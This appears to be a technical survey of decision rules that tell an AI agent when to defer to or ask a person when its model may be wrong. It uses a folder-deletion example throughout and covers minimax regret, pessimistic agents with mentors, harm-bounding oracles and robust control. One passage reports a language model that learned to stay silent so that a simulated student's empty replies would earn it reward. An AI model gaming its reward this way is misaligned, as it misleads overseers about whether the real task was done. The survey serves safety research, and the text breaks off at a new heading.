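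The robot first works out which permissions could matter. It plans the best route with everything allowed, and this route crosses the carpet. It then rules out the carpet and plans again, and the new route moves a box and opens a door. It continues until no new features turn up. Some boxes and doors never appear on any of these routes, so it has no reason to ask about them. If it can ask only one question, covering a few features, it chooses the one that minimises the largest amount by which a different question could have turned out better.

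Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 simulated trials on a grid with ten carpets. Their method always found the question that minimized the maximum regret, and was faster than checking every combination. A simpler method that added features greedily did nearly as well for questions about very few carpets, but fell behind when the robot could ask about four out of ten that mattered. In a follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, the robot starts without any safe route and tries to find one using the fewest questions in expectation, which requires probabilities for the answers.

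Recent work has extended these methods. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) consider every reward function that fits the feedback a system has received, and choose the output with the smallest worst-case loss. If that loss is still too large, the system needs either more feedback or a weaker guarantee. *High-dimensional Regret Minimization* (2025) deals with choices between options that have many attributes, and lets people skip questions or stop early.

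*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out two limitations of the standard regret method. The method can estimate how large the remaining regret might be, but can't predict how many questions it will take to reach a target. A low estimate for one set of policies also doesn't show that the system has learned what people value, so the guarantee may not hold if the available policies change.

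The value of a question also depends on what the agent already knows. *From Questions to Decisions* therefore calculates two regrets for each hidden fact, one for an agent that knows none of the other hidden facts and one for an agent that knows all of them. The benchmark's designers can calculate these regrets because they hid the facts themselves, but an agent can't do so for a fact it has never considered.

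### An option the agent never takes

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected that adding an option can change which of the original options minimises the largest regret. Savage compares this to a customer who asks for chicken, then switches to duck on hearing that the butcher also has goose.

This can stop an agent from asking. Suppose the company introduces a bonus for reporting unprotected folders, but the agent must report the folder immediately, before the user can reply. A correct report gains 15 points, and a false alarm loses 1,000. Reporting has a largest regret of 1,010, so the agent doesn't do it. But if the folder is the only copy, leaving it alone or asking now means missing the bonus. The largest regret of leaving the folder alone rises from 10 to 15, and that of asking rises from 1 to 16. Adding an option the agent rejects therefore makes it leave the folder alone instead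 of asking.

Savage replied that nobody claims the criterion picks the best option. He saw it as a rule of thumb for cases where people can't say what is best. He also noted that a consistent ranking of all the options would remove the problem, but that any sensible ranking amounts to having probabilities. An agent that avoided Chernoff's objection this way would be relying on its own beliefs again.

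### Likely and unlikely dangers count alike

An agent that ignores probabilities asks about a one-in-a-billion danger as readily as a one-in-20 danger. If one folder in 10,000 is an only copy, the agent loses 10,000 points in interruptions for every 1,000 it saves. Savage himself later rejected the criterion, and the preface to the 1972 edition of his book lists minimax rules among the "ill-founded" methods of statistics.

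One response is to weight each regret by its probability, as Wilde and colleagues do when they choose which paths to show. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) also uses expected regret, to model when people ask for clarification. But when an answer would settle the matter, expected regret is the same as VOI, so an agent that puts the danger at one in 10,000 again deletes the folder without asking. Leaving out every danger below some minimum probability has a similar problem, because a minimum of 0.1% would remove this danger from the agent's list.

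Savage suggested another version for groups whose members disagree about the probabilities, such as when one adviser puts the danger at 5% and another at 0.01%. Each member works out how much worse each option is than the one they think best, and the group picks the option whose largest shortfall across members is smallest.

| | Shortfall according to the adviser at 5% | Shortfall according to the adviser at 0.01% | Largest shortfall |
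|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the folder | 49 | 0 | 49 |
| Leave the folder alone | 8.5 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Ask, then act on the answer | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The group asks, but if both advisers put the danger at 0.01%, it deletes the folder, so this version takes likelihood into account. It also lets one doubter outweigh any number of confident colleagues, which Savage called undemocratic. That could be an advantage for an agent that may be overconfident, but only if at least one adviser has the doubt. Several copies of the same model might all be confident in the same mistake.

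### Dangers missing from the list

Minimax regret protects the agent only against the possibilities it considers. If the only one it considers is that every folder has a backup, deleting has a regret of 0 and asking has a regret of 1, so it deletes the folder. Eilat and Eliaz's limit is also 0 for this agent, because they assume that what people already know is incomplete but correct. Zhang and colleagues' robot has the same weakness. It will ask about a carpet or a door, but if nobody has told it that noise could wake a baby, it won't ask about noise or avoid making it.

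One reply is that listing a danger is easier than estimating its probability. A designer who knows that backups sometimes fail can list that possibility without deciding whether it happens once in 20 folders or once in 10,000. This would help the agent that is overconfident about its backups, but not the one that has never heard of court orders.

The agent could add a catch-all for serious harms it has not thought of and, unlike a VOI agent, it wouldn't have to give this a probability. But even if the user confirms that another copy exists, the catch-all remains, so deletion still has a possible regret of 1,000. The agent can delete the folder only if it treats some answer, such as the user's permission, as ruling out every reason against deletion at once.

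Leaving the folder alone could also do harm that the agent hasn't thought of, for example if a privacy law requires the company to erase the records. An agent that added a catch-all for every action would need permission even to open the backup log.

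## The case for acting on the worst plausible model

Maximin is a simpler cautious rule than minimax regret. It picks the option whose worst possible outcome is best and, like minimax regret, ignores how likely the agent thinks each possibility is.

### Why plain maximin doesn't ask

With the higher stakes, the folder example looks like this.

| | If another copy exists | If this is the only copy | Worst outcome |
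|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the folder | 10 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Leave the folder alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then act on the answer | 9 | −1 | −1 |

The maximin agent leaves the folder alone without asking. In the worst case, the user would say that the folder is the only copy, and the agent would still leave it alone but lose a point for interrupting. Asking helps only if another copy exists, and maximin ignores that case. An overconfident VOI agent also assigns almost no value to asking, but it then deletes the folder. The maximin agent never loses records, but it gives up the gains from deleting folders that are safe to delete.

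Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove a general result of this kind. A policy maker chooses between a new policy and the status quo, using data that might not settle which is better however much of it there is. The theorem has two conditions. In at least one possible state of the world, the new policy must be no better than the status quo. The status quo must also have as bad a worst case in states like that as it has overall:

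$$\inf_{\theta} W(0,\theta) \;=\; \inf_{\theta:\,U(\theta)\le 0} W(0,\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the state of the world, $W(0,\theta)$ is welfare under the status quo, $U(\theta)$ is the gain from switching to the new policy, and inf stands for the lowest value. Under these conditions, keeping the status quo regardless of the data is optimal by the maximin standard.

The proof starts with the states where switching doesn't help. In those states, no rule can do better than the status quo, however good its data. So any rule's worst outcome is no better than the status quo's worst outcome in those states, which by the second condition is also the status quo's worst outcome overall. In the paper's main example, a policy maker has estimates of how well a policy worked in other countries. Under maximin, the policy maker never adopts the policy, even if it was a great success in all of them.

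The theorem allows ties. If asking about the folder were free, asking and leaving the folder alone would both have a worst outcome of 0. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that when both policies could turn out arbitrarily badly, every rule is typically maximin optimal.

They trace the concern back at least to Savage's 1951 paper. In 2004 the economist Charles Manski showed something similar for a decision about whether to adopt an innovation when the payoff of the status quo is fixed. The folder fits that setting because leaving it alone always yields 0.

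A maximin agent can prefer to ask when doing nothing is also dangerous. Suppose a privacy law might require the company to erase the records, and leaving them in place would lose 500 points if it does. Leaving the folder alone now has its worst outcome when deletion is right, so the theorem's second condition fails. If the user knows whether the law applies and whether another copy exists, the worst outcome of asking is −1, so the maximin agent asks.

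### The worst of the plausible models

An agent could instead consider the worst case only among the possibilities it finds plausible. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an idealised agent that does this. They cite a 2003 study by Chris Gaskett, which found that extreme pessimism harmed learning agents more than it helped them.

Their agent is a reinforcement learner that tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, where each reward is a number from 0 to 1. It has a list of world-models, each of which gives the probability of every possible observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far and the agent's next action. The agent gives each world-model a starting probability and updates it by Bayes' rule.

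At each step, the agent goes through its world-models from the most probable to the least, until their probabilities add up to more than a fixed share $\beta$. If three models have probabilities of 80%, 17% and 3%, and $\beta$ is 0.95, the agent keeps the first two. It then chooses the policy that does best in the worst of the models it has kept:

$$\pi^{\beta} = \arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^{\beta}} V_{\nu}^{\pi}$$

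Here $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}$ is the set of models the agent has kept, and $V_{\nu}^{\pi}$ is the reward it expects from policy $\pi$ if model $\nu$ is right, with later rewards counting for less. With a higher $\beta$, the agent keeps more models and is more cautious.

Such an agent explores very little, because an untested action is likely to turn out badly in at least one plausible model. Cohen and Hutter therefore give it a mentor, a human or a trusted program that can choose an action in its place. The agent also has a list of mentor-models, which are guesses about how the mentor behaves, and updates their probabilities each time the mentor acts. It decides whether to defer as follows:

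- It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, with more probable models more likely to come up.
- It works out how much reward that mentor would collect in that world.
- It defers if this is higher than the worst-case value of its own best policy by more than a random positive margin.

Suppose the agent's best policy has a worst-case value of 0.6 and the mentor it has drawn would get 0.9. If the margin is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the agent has a 15% chance of deferring. It also defers whenever its best policy has a worst-case value of zero.

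The mentor doesn't have to check the agent's plans. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor might not recognise that a course of action leads to disaster, yet be very unlikely to take it by accident when acting alone.

### Events that have never happened before

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world-model and the mentor's true policy are both on the agent's lists. They then prove that, in the long run, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. They don't show how long either takes.

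The agent can also outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and another that earns 0.5. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing the better action more than half the time.

Their main safety result is about events that have never happened before. An event here is anything that a program could recognise from the record of the agent's observations and actions, within set limits on time and memory. For any such event $E$, the probability that the agent is never the first to cause it is at least

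$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the starting probability of the true world-model. The proof uses an altered copy of that model, identical until $E$ happens, after which all reward stops forever. The number $c_E$ is the altered model's starting probability divided by the true model's.

Until $E$ happens, the two models make the same predictions, so no data can change the ratio between their probabilities. If $\beta$ is high enough, the doctored model stays in the plausible set. Any action that would cause $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another action. If every policy has a worst-case value of zero, the agent defers to the mentor.

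Suppose the agent at the server has never deleted a folder that was missing from the backup log. In one doctored model, reward stops as soon as it deletes one. Thousands of safe deletions of other folders would make a VOI agent more confident, but they are no more evidence against this model than against the true one. With a high enough $\beta$, the agent defers to the mentor on the unlisted folder or leaves it alone, even if nobody has told it that backups can fail.

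The theorem covers only the first time an event happens. If the mentor deletes one unlisted folder, the next such deletion is no longer unprecedented. The agent's record must also distinguish the dangerous case from safe ones. If folders without a backup look the same in the record as folders with one, deleting a folder without a backup doesn't count as a new event.

### The agent's beliefs still decide what is plausible

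The agent's own probabilities determine which models are in the plausible set. Suppose it has only two models of the folder, one in which another copy exists and one in which no other copy exists. The table shows how high $\beta$ has to be for the agent to consider the danger.

| Agent's probability of "only copy" | Smallest β that lets the danger in |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 |
| 0.5% | 0.995 |
| 0.01% | 0.9999 |
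| 0.001% | 0.99999 |
| 0 | None |

An agent that puts the danger at 0.01% deletes the folder if its $\beta$ is 0.999, even though that value sounds very cautious. With a $\beta$ of 0.9999, it treats the danger as seriously as a certainty and leaves the folder alone. It would then rarely defer, because even a mentor who knew which folders were safe could gain at most 10 points on a scale from −1,000 to 10. With a margin spread evenly between 0 and 2, the agent would defer about once in 200 folders.

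Because the pessimistic agent ignores everything outside the plausible set, it can be less cautious than a VOI agent with the same beliefs. Take the agent that considers only two rates at which a folder is the only copy, one in 10,000 and one in two, when the real rate is 5%. After it has seen 20 folders, one of them an only copy, it is about 99.05% confident in the lower rate. A VOI agent still takes into account the 0.95% chance of the higher rate, so it asks. With a $\beta$ of 0.99, the pessimistic agent considers only the lower rate and deletes the folder.

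The deferral rule doesn't prevent this. If the agent draws the world in which half of the folders hold the only copies of their files, even a mentor who knows which folders are safe to delete would average only 5 points. The agent expects 9.9 points from deletion, so it doesn't defer. The rule is good at finding mentors who could earn more than the agent expects, but it may miss a mentor whose advantage lies in avoiding a disaster.

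Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, weigh the models differently. They consider a set of theories of the world, one of which is right. If all the theories are equally plausible, the highest estimate of harm among them is sure not to understate the risk. When some theories are more plausible than others, their method multiplies each theory's estimate of harm by the theory's probability, picks the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's estimate to decide whether to block the action.

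After 20 folders, this method picks the rate of one in two, because that rate's probability times its chance of harm (0.95% × 50%) is larger than the lower rate's (99.05% × 0.01%). It estimates a 50% chance of harm, so a system that blocked anything above 1% would stop the deletion. After 40 folders, two of which were the only copies of their contents, the probability of the higher rate has dropped to about 0.009%. The method now picks the lower rate and estimates a 0.01% chance of harm, so the system would allow the deletion. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough independent data, the estimate won't be below the true chance of harm, but only if the true theory starts with some probability, and in this example it has none.

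The guarantee about unprecedented events is just as sensitive to the starting probabilities. If the true world-model starts at 1% and the doctored one at a thousandth of that, the designer needs a $\beta$ of 0.9999999 to be 99% sure that the agent won't be the first to cause the event. If the doctored model starts a thousand times lower still, the same $\beta$ guarantees nothing. The designer therefore has to know roughly how little probability the agent gives to a danger nobody has thought of.

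Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act at first, so that the true model gains probability before the agent takes over. This raises $w(\mu)$, but it can't raise $c_E$, because no observation made before the event can favour the doctored model over the true one.

### A list with almost everything on it

Cohen and Hutter suggest making the list enormous. It could include essentially every world-model that a computer program can express, and they think it would then be harmless to assume that the truth is on the list. The list would also contain a doctored model for every event that a program can recognise, so none of these dangers would start with zero probability.

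Nobody could run the agent, because it would have to update the probabilities of infinitely many programs and plan against the worst of those it kept. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates the agent, but it is practical only when the world-models are very simple. They hope that better shortcuts for Bayesian reasoning will eventually help. The paper reports no experiments.

A longer list rules out probabilities of zero, but not very small ones. The usual way to spread probability over programs is to halve it for every extra bit of length. A danger that takes 30 more bits to describe than another therefore starts out about a billion times less probable.

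Cohen and Hutter also expect a very pessimistic agent to be useful, because people often miss patterns that are 99% likely to be real given what they have observed. An agent with a $\beta$ of 0.99 could still exploit those patterns.

### Asking when the models disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) applies the same idea to an agent that tries only to imitate a particular person. The agent keeps a set of its most probable models of that person and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These minimums add up to less than 1 whenever the models disagree, and with the remaining probability the agent asks the person to choose.

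Suppose one model gives a 90% chance that a careful administrator would delete the folder and a 10% chance that they would keep it, while another gives 20% and 80%. The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any model gives it, so it deletes the folder with a probability of 20%, keeps it with a probability of 10%, and asks with the remaining 70%. It doesn't need to estimate what an answer is worth. But if every model in the set gives deletion a 99% chance, the agent almost never asks, even if all the models are wrong.

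In a simulated test, the agent learned to choose restaurants for three demanding clients of a travel agency. It had about half a million models of the employee it was imitating, one of which was right. In 20 runs, it asked an average of 487 times while making about 12,300 recommendations, and no client left.

The theory guarantees that questions become rarer over time. It also shows that the true model is likely to stay in the set, as long as the threshold for entry is far below that model's starting probability. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they can offer no general guidance on estimating this probability, and that assuming the true model is on the list is unrealistic in many settings.

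*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to prefer the cautious imitator to an ordinary Bayesian one. Developers often train a language model to earn reward while penalising it for straying too far from a base model that imitates people. In a new situation, a Bayesian imitator gives some probability to actions that people would never take, because it can't rule them out. A reward-seeking system can then exploit those actions.

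They tested this with a language model that played a teacher and earned more reward when a simulated student's replies were more positive. The model learned to say nothing for much of the conversation, despite a limit on how far it could depart from the base model. The student often said nothing back, and these empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward.

If a system uses the cautious imitator as its base and stays close to it, the system also stays close to the real person, provided the true model is in the plausible set. When the imitator can't choose an action, the system asks for help. Nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator. A group of separately trained models could stand in for the plausible set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers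 all the relevant possibilities.

### Raising the imagined stakes

The most recent version drops the plausible set. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a Bayesian agent that averages over all its models. Its actual rewards stay between 0 and 1, but it believes they could fall as low as $-L$, a very large loss. Once it is used to rewards near the top of the range it believes possible, it expects that trying something new could gain it little and might lose it a great deal.

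A mentor takes over whenever the value of the agent's best plan falls to −1 or below, and also at random times that become less frequent. If a plan has a probability $q$ of leading to a permanent reward of $-L$, its value is at most $1-(L+1)q$. If $q$ is 0.01% for every plan the agent can find, an $L$ of 19,999 is enough to make the mentor take over. A large $L$ can't help with a danger to which the agent assigns zero probability, just as raising the stakes can't in the folder example, so Ebtekar and Cohen also give the agent an enormous list of models.

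This agent comes with stronger guarantees than the 2020 one. It can have several mentors, and the share of steps on which it does noticeably worse than the best of them shrinks at a known rate. The expected number of times it hands over for safety, over its whole life, is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

where $\gamma$, a number below 1, sets how much weight it gives to later rewards. If $L$ is large enough, the agent is certain never to be the first to cause a given event, rather than just very likely not to be. But the $L$ required doubles with every extra bit in the shortest program that recognises the event, and so does the limit on the number of handovers. A designer who wants protection from dangers that nobody has described has to guess how long that program might be.

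The agent is still impossible to compute exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen note that it can't tell good novelty from bad. The first deletion after a routine software update might look as dangerous to it as the first deletion of a folder with no backup.

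## The case for bounding how wrong the model can be

An agent can allow for error in its model by assuming that the truth lies within a stated distance of it, rather than by compiling an enormous list of models. It then looks for a choice that works acceptably wherever the truth lies within that distance.

### How far off a computed value can be

One measure of distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event:

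$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_{E}\,|P(E) - Q(E)|$$

Here $P$ is the agent's distribution and $Q$ is the true one. If the agent puts the danger at 0.01%, the true probability is 5%, and $P$ and $Q$ match on everything else, the distance between them is 0.0499.

If the distance between $P$ and $Q$ is at most $\varepsilon$, we can turn $P$ into $Q$ by moving at most $\varepsilon$ of probability from some outcomes to others. This changes the average of a quantity by at most $R\varepsilon$, where $R$ is the difference between the quantity's highest and lowest values.

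For a question, the relevant quantity is the payoff the agent gets if it asks minus the payoff it gets if it doesn't. If payoffs span a range $B$ from best to worst, asking can gain at most $B$, and a misleading answer can lose at most $B$, so this quantity has a range of $2B$. The computed value of the question is its average under $P$, and the true value is its average under $Q$, with the agent making the same choices in both. Therefore

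$$|\text{computed value} - \text{true value}| \;\leq\; 2B\varepsilon$$

If the answer is always right and settles the matter, it can't lead to a worse choice, and the limit halves to $B\varepsilon$.

In the folder example with the higher stakes, payoffs run from −1,000 to 10, so $B$ is 1,010. The agent that puts the danger at 0.01% computes that the user's answer is worth 0.1 points, and it loses 1 point by asking. The general bound guarantees that the true value is below 1 if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.00045. A direct calculation allows a larger error. If the user is fully reliable, asking saves this agent 1,000 points when the folder is the only copy and nothing otherwise, so the true value is at most 0.1 + 1,000$\varepsilon$. Declining to ask is therefore safe only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.0009.

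The bound also works for an agent that gives the danger zero probability. That agent computes a value of 0 for asking, but the true value could be as high as 1,000$\varepsilon$, so it should ask once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.001. With the bound, higher stakes lower this threshold. If deleting an only copy loses 20,000 points, the agent should ask once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.00005.

This resembles giving every danger a minimum probability, except that $\varepsilon$ limits their total probability. The agent also doesn't have to name the danger to put an upper limit on the value of asking whether there is any reason to keep the folder. It needs to know only that it would keep the folder if the user said yes, and how large the loss from a wrong deletion could be. The size of that loss is still an assumption, as it was for the catch-all hypothesis, and if it is set too low, the upper limit will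 be too low as well.

### Worst cases for actions and for questions

An agent can use the distance by comparing the worst expected payoff of each option within it. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, an agent that puts the probability of danger at 0.01% has a worst case of 1.01%. At that probability, deleting the folder yields −0.2 points, leaving it alone yields 0, and asking yields 8.9, so the agent asks. It asks whenever its own probability plus $\varepsilon$ is between 0.001 and 0.9. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, every distribution is possible, so the agent is back to plain maximin and doesn't ask.

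The result reverses if the agent instead takes the worst case of the question's value. For an agent that would otherwise delete the folder, that value is 1,000 times the danger, so its worst case is zero and the agent never asks. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* proves a general version for experiments valued by how much they reveal. As the allowance for error grows without limit, the worst-case value of every experiment falls to zero, because the results might have nothing to do with the quantity under study. This method makes sense for choosing between experiments, since it favours those that remain informative if the model is somewhat wrong, but it is a poor way to decide whether to ask at all.

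*Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (2026) assumes the worst case for the starting probabilities of someone choosing what to find out, and shows how to reformulate the problem so a computer can solve it.

### Robust control

Robust control sets a price on distance in place of a fixed limit. It grew out of control theory, the study of how to keep changing systems stable, and the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted it for economics. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, treat the problem as a game against an opponent who picks the distribution that does the most harm. The opponent is imaginary, a device for finding out how fragile a decision is. The agent scores each action by

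$$V(a) = \min_{p}\,\{\,E_p\,U(a) + \xi\,D(p \,\|\, q)\,\}$$

Here $q$ is the agent's model, $p$ is an alternative distribution, and $D$ is their relative entropy (the Kullback–Leibler divergence in Berk's theorem). The number $\xi$ sets the penalty, and a larger $\xi$ means the agent trusts its model more.

*Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2014) shows that the worst distribution is the model's own distribution with each outcome's probability multiplied by an exponential function of the loss, then rescaled so the probabilities add up to 1. For the agent that gives "only copy" a probability of 0.01%, a $\xi$ of 280 makes the odds of that outcome about 37 times higher when the agent considers deletion, which raises its probability to 0.37%. Deletion's expected utility falls from 9.9 to 6.3. The penalty adds back 2.7, for a score of 9.0, about the same as the score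 for asking. With any smaller $\xi$, the agent asks. An agent that gives "only copy" a probability of 0.001% starts asking when $\xi$ falls to about 156.

*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) extends this to an agent with several models and derives the rule from axioms about rational choice. The agent has "structured" models, which it has scientific or practical reasons to consider, but fears that none of them is right. It therefore also considers "unstructured" distributions, which have no such support, and penalises each by its distance from the nearest structured model. If the penalty is infinite for everything outside the structured set, the rule becomes a worst-case choice over the structured models. The paper calls such an agent neutral towards misspecification, because it worries about which of its models is right but not that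 all of them may be wrong.

### Whether the concern should fade

A model that has predicted well for years seems to deserve more trust. Lanzani, in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, describes an agent whose concern depends on its record. After $t$ decisions, the concern is

$$\Lambda = \frac{1}{c\,t}\,\log\frac{\text{probability of the record under the best alternative}}{\text{probability of the record under the agent's best model}}$$

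The alternatives come from a much wider set of distributions that includes the true one, $c$ is a constant, and $\Lambda$ replaces $1/\xi$.

Lanzani proves that, with a suitable $c$, the agent's long-run average payoff is at least roughly what it could guarantee whatever happened. When its models are nearly right, the agent also loses almost nothing by being cautious. An agent that simply maximises expected utility lacks the first guarantee, so the agent at 0.01% can lose points on average even though it could guarantee 0 by leaving every folder alone.

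The guarantee holds only if the agent sees the outcomes that determine its payoff. Suppose every lost record leads to a complaint, complaints follow 5% of deletions, and the model predicts 0.01%. If the agent keeps deleting, the concern settles at about 0.26/$c$. But if nobody looks for the records for years, every deletion seems to succeed. The model then fits the outcomes the agent sees almost perfectly, the concern falls almost to zero, and the agent ends up deleting without asking.

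Caution can also remove the evidence that justified it. If the agent settles on one action, its concern that its models are wrong comes to depend only on how well they predict that action's results. In Lanzani's main application, a central bank's model explains the results of a conservative policy well and those of an aggressive policy badly. The bank becomes confident under the conservative policy, switches to the aggressive one, is surprised by the results, and switches back. An agent that responded to complaints by leaving folders alone would likewise see nothing unexpected, and might start deleting again.

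Concern that the model is wrong also doesn't always push behaviour in the right direction. Lanzani considers a buyer who doesn't realise that sellers of better goods ask higher prices, and so bids too low. The results don't fit the buyer's model, and the resulting concern makes a bid of zero more attractive, because only that bid has a certain payoff.

### Events the model rules out

Relative entropy and total variation differ most when the model gives an event zero probability. Both belong to a family of distances called φ-divergences:

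$$D_{\phi}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{s} q(s)\,\phi\!\left(\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\right)$$

If $q(s)$ is zero, the ratio is undefined. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) sets out the usual convention, which replaces the term for $s$ with $p(s)$ times the limit of $\phi(t)/t$ as $t$ grows. For relative entropy, $\phi(t) = t\ln t - t + 1$ and the limit is infinite, so any distribution that gives $s$ positive probability is infinitely far from $q$. For total variation, $\phi(t) = |t-1|/2$ and the limit is only 1/2.

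The table shows the smallest distance at which an agent that compares worst cases will ask about the folder.

| Agent's probability of "only copy" | Total variation | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0009 | 0.0014 |
| 0.001% | 0.00099 | 0.0036 |
| 0.0001% | 0.000999 | 0.0059 |
| 0 | 0.001 | None |

A limit on relative entropy, however large, excludes every danger to which the model gives zero probability. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues define a divergence so that the penalty is infinite for any distribution that gives weight to something the model rules out, and Lanzani assumes that every model gives some weight to whatever can happen. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, recognise a related problem: an agent that considered only what its starting probabilities over models allowed would leave out many of the distributions that worry it. They respond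 by altering the models themselves, but this only changes the probabilities of outcomes that the original models allow.

Relative entropy remains popular partly because the worst case is easy to calculate. Watson and Holmes also prove that it is the only distance in the family they consider that gives the same worst case whether the agent processes its data all at once or in parts. Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, question whether relative entropy is the right way to describe robustness.

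Using total variation doesn't guarantee that a method covers the missing dangers either. The review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) reports that most work uses a restricted version, which again leaves out events with zero probability under the model. The unrestricted version includes these events but treats them all alike, so it raises the chance that deleting a folder will start a fire as readily as the chance that the backup failed.

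### Many decisions and new evidence

The $2B\varepsilon$ bound covers a single question. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, studied agents that make a series of choices and learn from the results. Their main example is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and takes the action that is best under it. Over $H$ steps, an agent that starts with the wrong probabilities earns at most

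$$2H^2 B\varepsilon$$

less than one that starts with the right ones. For a single step, this has the same form as the bound on a question.

The square appears because an early difference in what the two agents do can change everything they see and earn afterwards. The total at stake is only $HB$, so with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 the bound is not useful after 50 steps. Simchowitz and colleagues show that no general bound can do much better. They also point out that some rules have no such bound. For example, if an agent always takes a certain action when there is any chance that it is best, a tiny change in its beliefs can completely change what it does.

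More data doesn't necessarily repair the error. In an example from *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024), safe options give an average reward of 1/2 and some risky ones give 3/4. An agent facing 1,000 rounds initially gives each risky option a one-in-a-million chance of being that good. With ten options, it has at most about a 1% chance of ever trying a risky one, so it almost certainly keeps missing out on 1/4 per round. *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* (2026) derives the minimum exploration required in a drug trial when the prior is confidently wrong. A designer can calculate this minimum before the trial starts, but can't tell from it whether the prior is wrong.

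New evidence can also make a small error large. Suppose the server displays a warning for one folder in 1,000, and the agent believes the warning is harmless. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.0009 is a small error across all folders, but all of it could concern the folders with the warning, and up to 90% of those could be the only copies of their data. A margin that justified deleting a folder before the warning appeared no longer justifies it afterwards.

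With a finite number of possible observations, a small enough $\varepsilon$ solves this problem. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) shows that no $\varepsilon$ is small enough for very precise measurements on a continuous scale, because the model gives almost no probability to any particular reading. In the paper's example, two nearly identical models both estimate an average of about 0.5. The second makes readings in a narrow band around 0.5 a billion times less likely unless an unknown parameter is above 0.999. After a single reading of 0.5, the first still estimates 0.5, but the second estimates nearly 1.

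The second model looks contrived because it depends on knowing the reading in advance. Owhadi and colleagues reply that any search for the worst model after seeing the data works this way, though they accept that there are other ways to measure robustness. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* reaches a similar conclusion about long-run learning, with an example in which an arbitrarily small error in a person's model changes what they end up believing.

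### Who sets the distance

These methods need a distance or a penalty, which the theory rarely supplies. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) leaves the degree of concern to the researcher, and *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) treats it as a measure of the decision-maker's fear. Watson and Holmes call choosing the size an open problem. An overconfident agent that chooses $\varepsilon$ from its own beliefs will choose one that is too small.

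One way to use evidence is to let the distance shrink as data accumulate. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models* gives the formula

$$r = \frac{\phi''(1)}{2n}\,\chi^2_{m-1,\,1-\alpha}$$

where $n$ is the number of observations, $m$ is the number of possible outcomes, and the last term is a standard statistical threshold for the chosen level of confidence. For relative entropy, two outcomes and 95% confidence, $r$ is about 1.92/$n$. But if the agent has checked ten folders and found no only copies, its estimate of the danger is zero, and relative entropy then rules out every higher rate. The formula doesn't apply to total variation, because $\phi$ has a sharp corner at 1.

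Lanzani describes another approach, which sets the concern by how easily a statistical test could tell the model from the worst case. If no only copies have turned up in 100 folders, a real rate of 1% would still produce that record 37% of the time, so the agent has little reason to rule out that rate. Hansen and Sargent suggest varying the penalties and looking at the worst cases they produce. A designer may have no opinion about a $\xi$ of 280, but can ask the people who run the backups whether a failure rate of 0.37% is believable.

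Staff could also check a random sample of folders. The agent at 0.01% can safely stop asking only if fewer than one folder in 1,000 is an only copy. To be 95% confident of that, staff would have to check about 3,000 folders and find no only copies. The result would hold only while the backups kept working the same way. Checking for missing copies would also provide no evidence about court orders, so it couldn't show how large $\varepsilon$ should be for a danger nobody thought to look for.

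## The case for asking by novelty or by chance

The remedies so far depend on someone getting a probability, a list of dangers or a limit on error roughly right. An agent could instead ask whenever a case is unlike the ones a person has already shown it how to handle. It could also ask about a random share of cases. Neither rule uses the agent's probability of being wrong, so even an agent that is certain every folder has a backup would ask some questions.

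### Heaven or Hell

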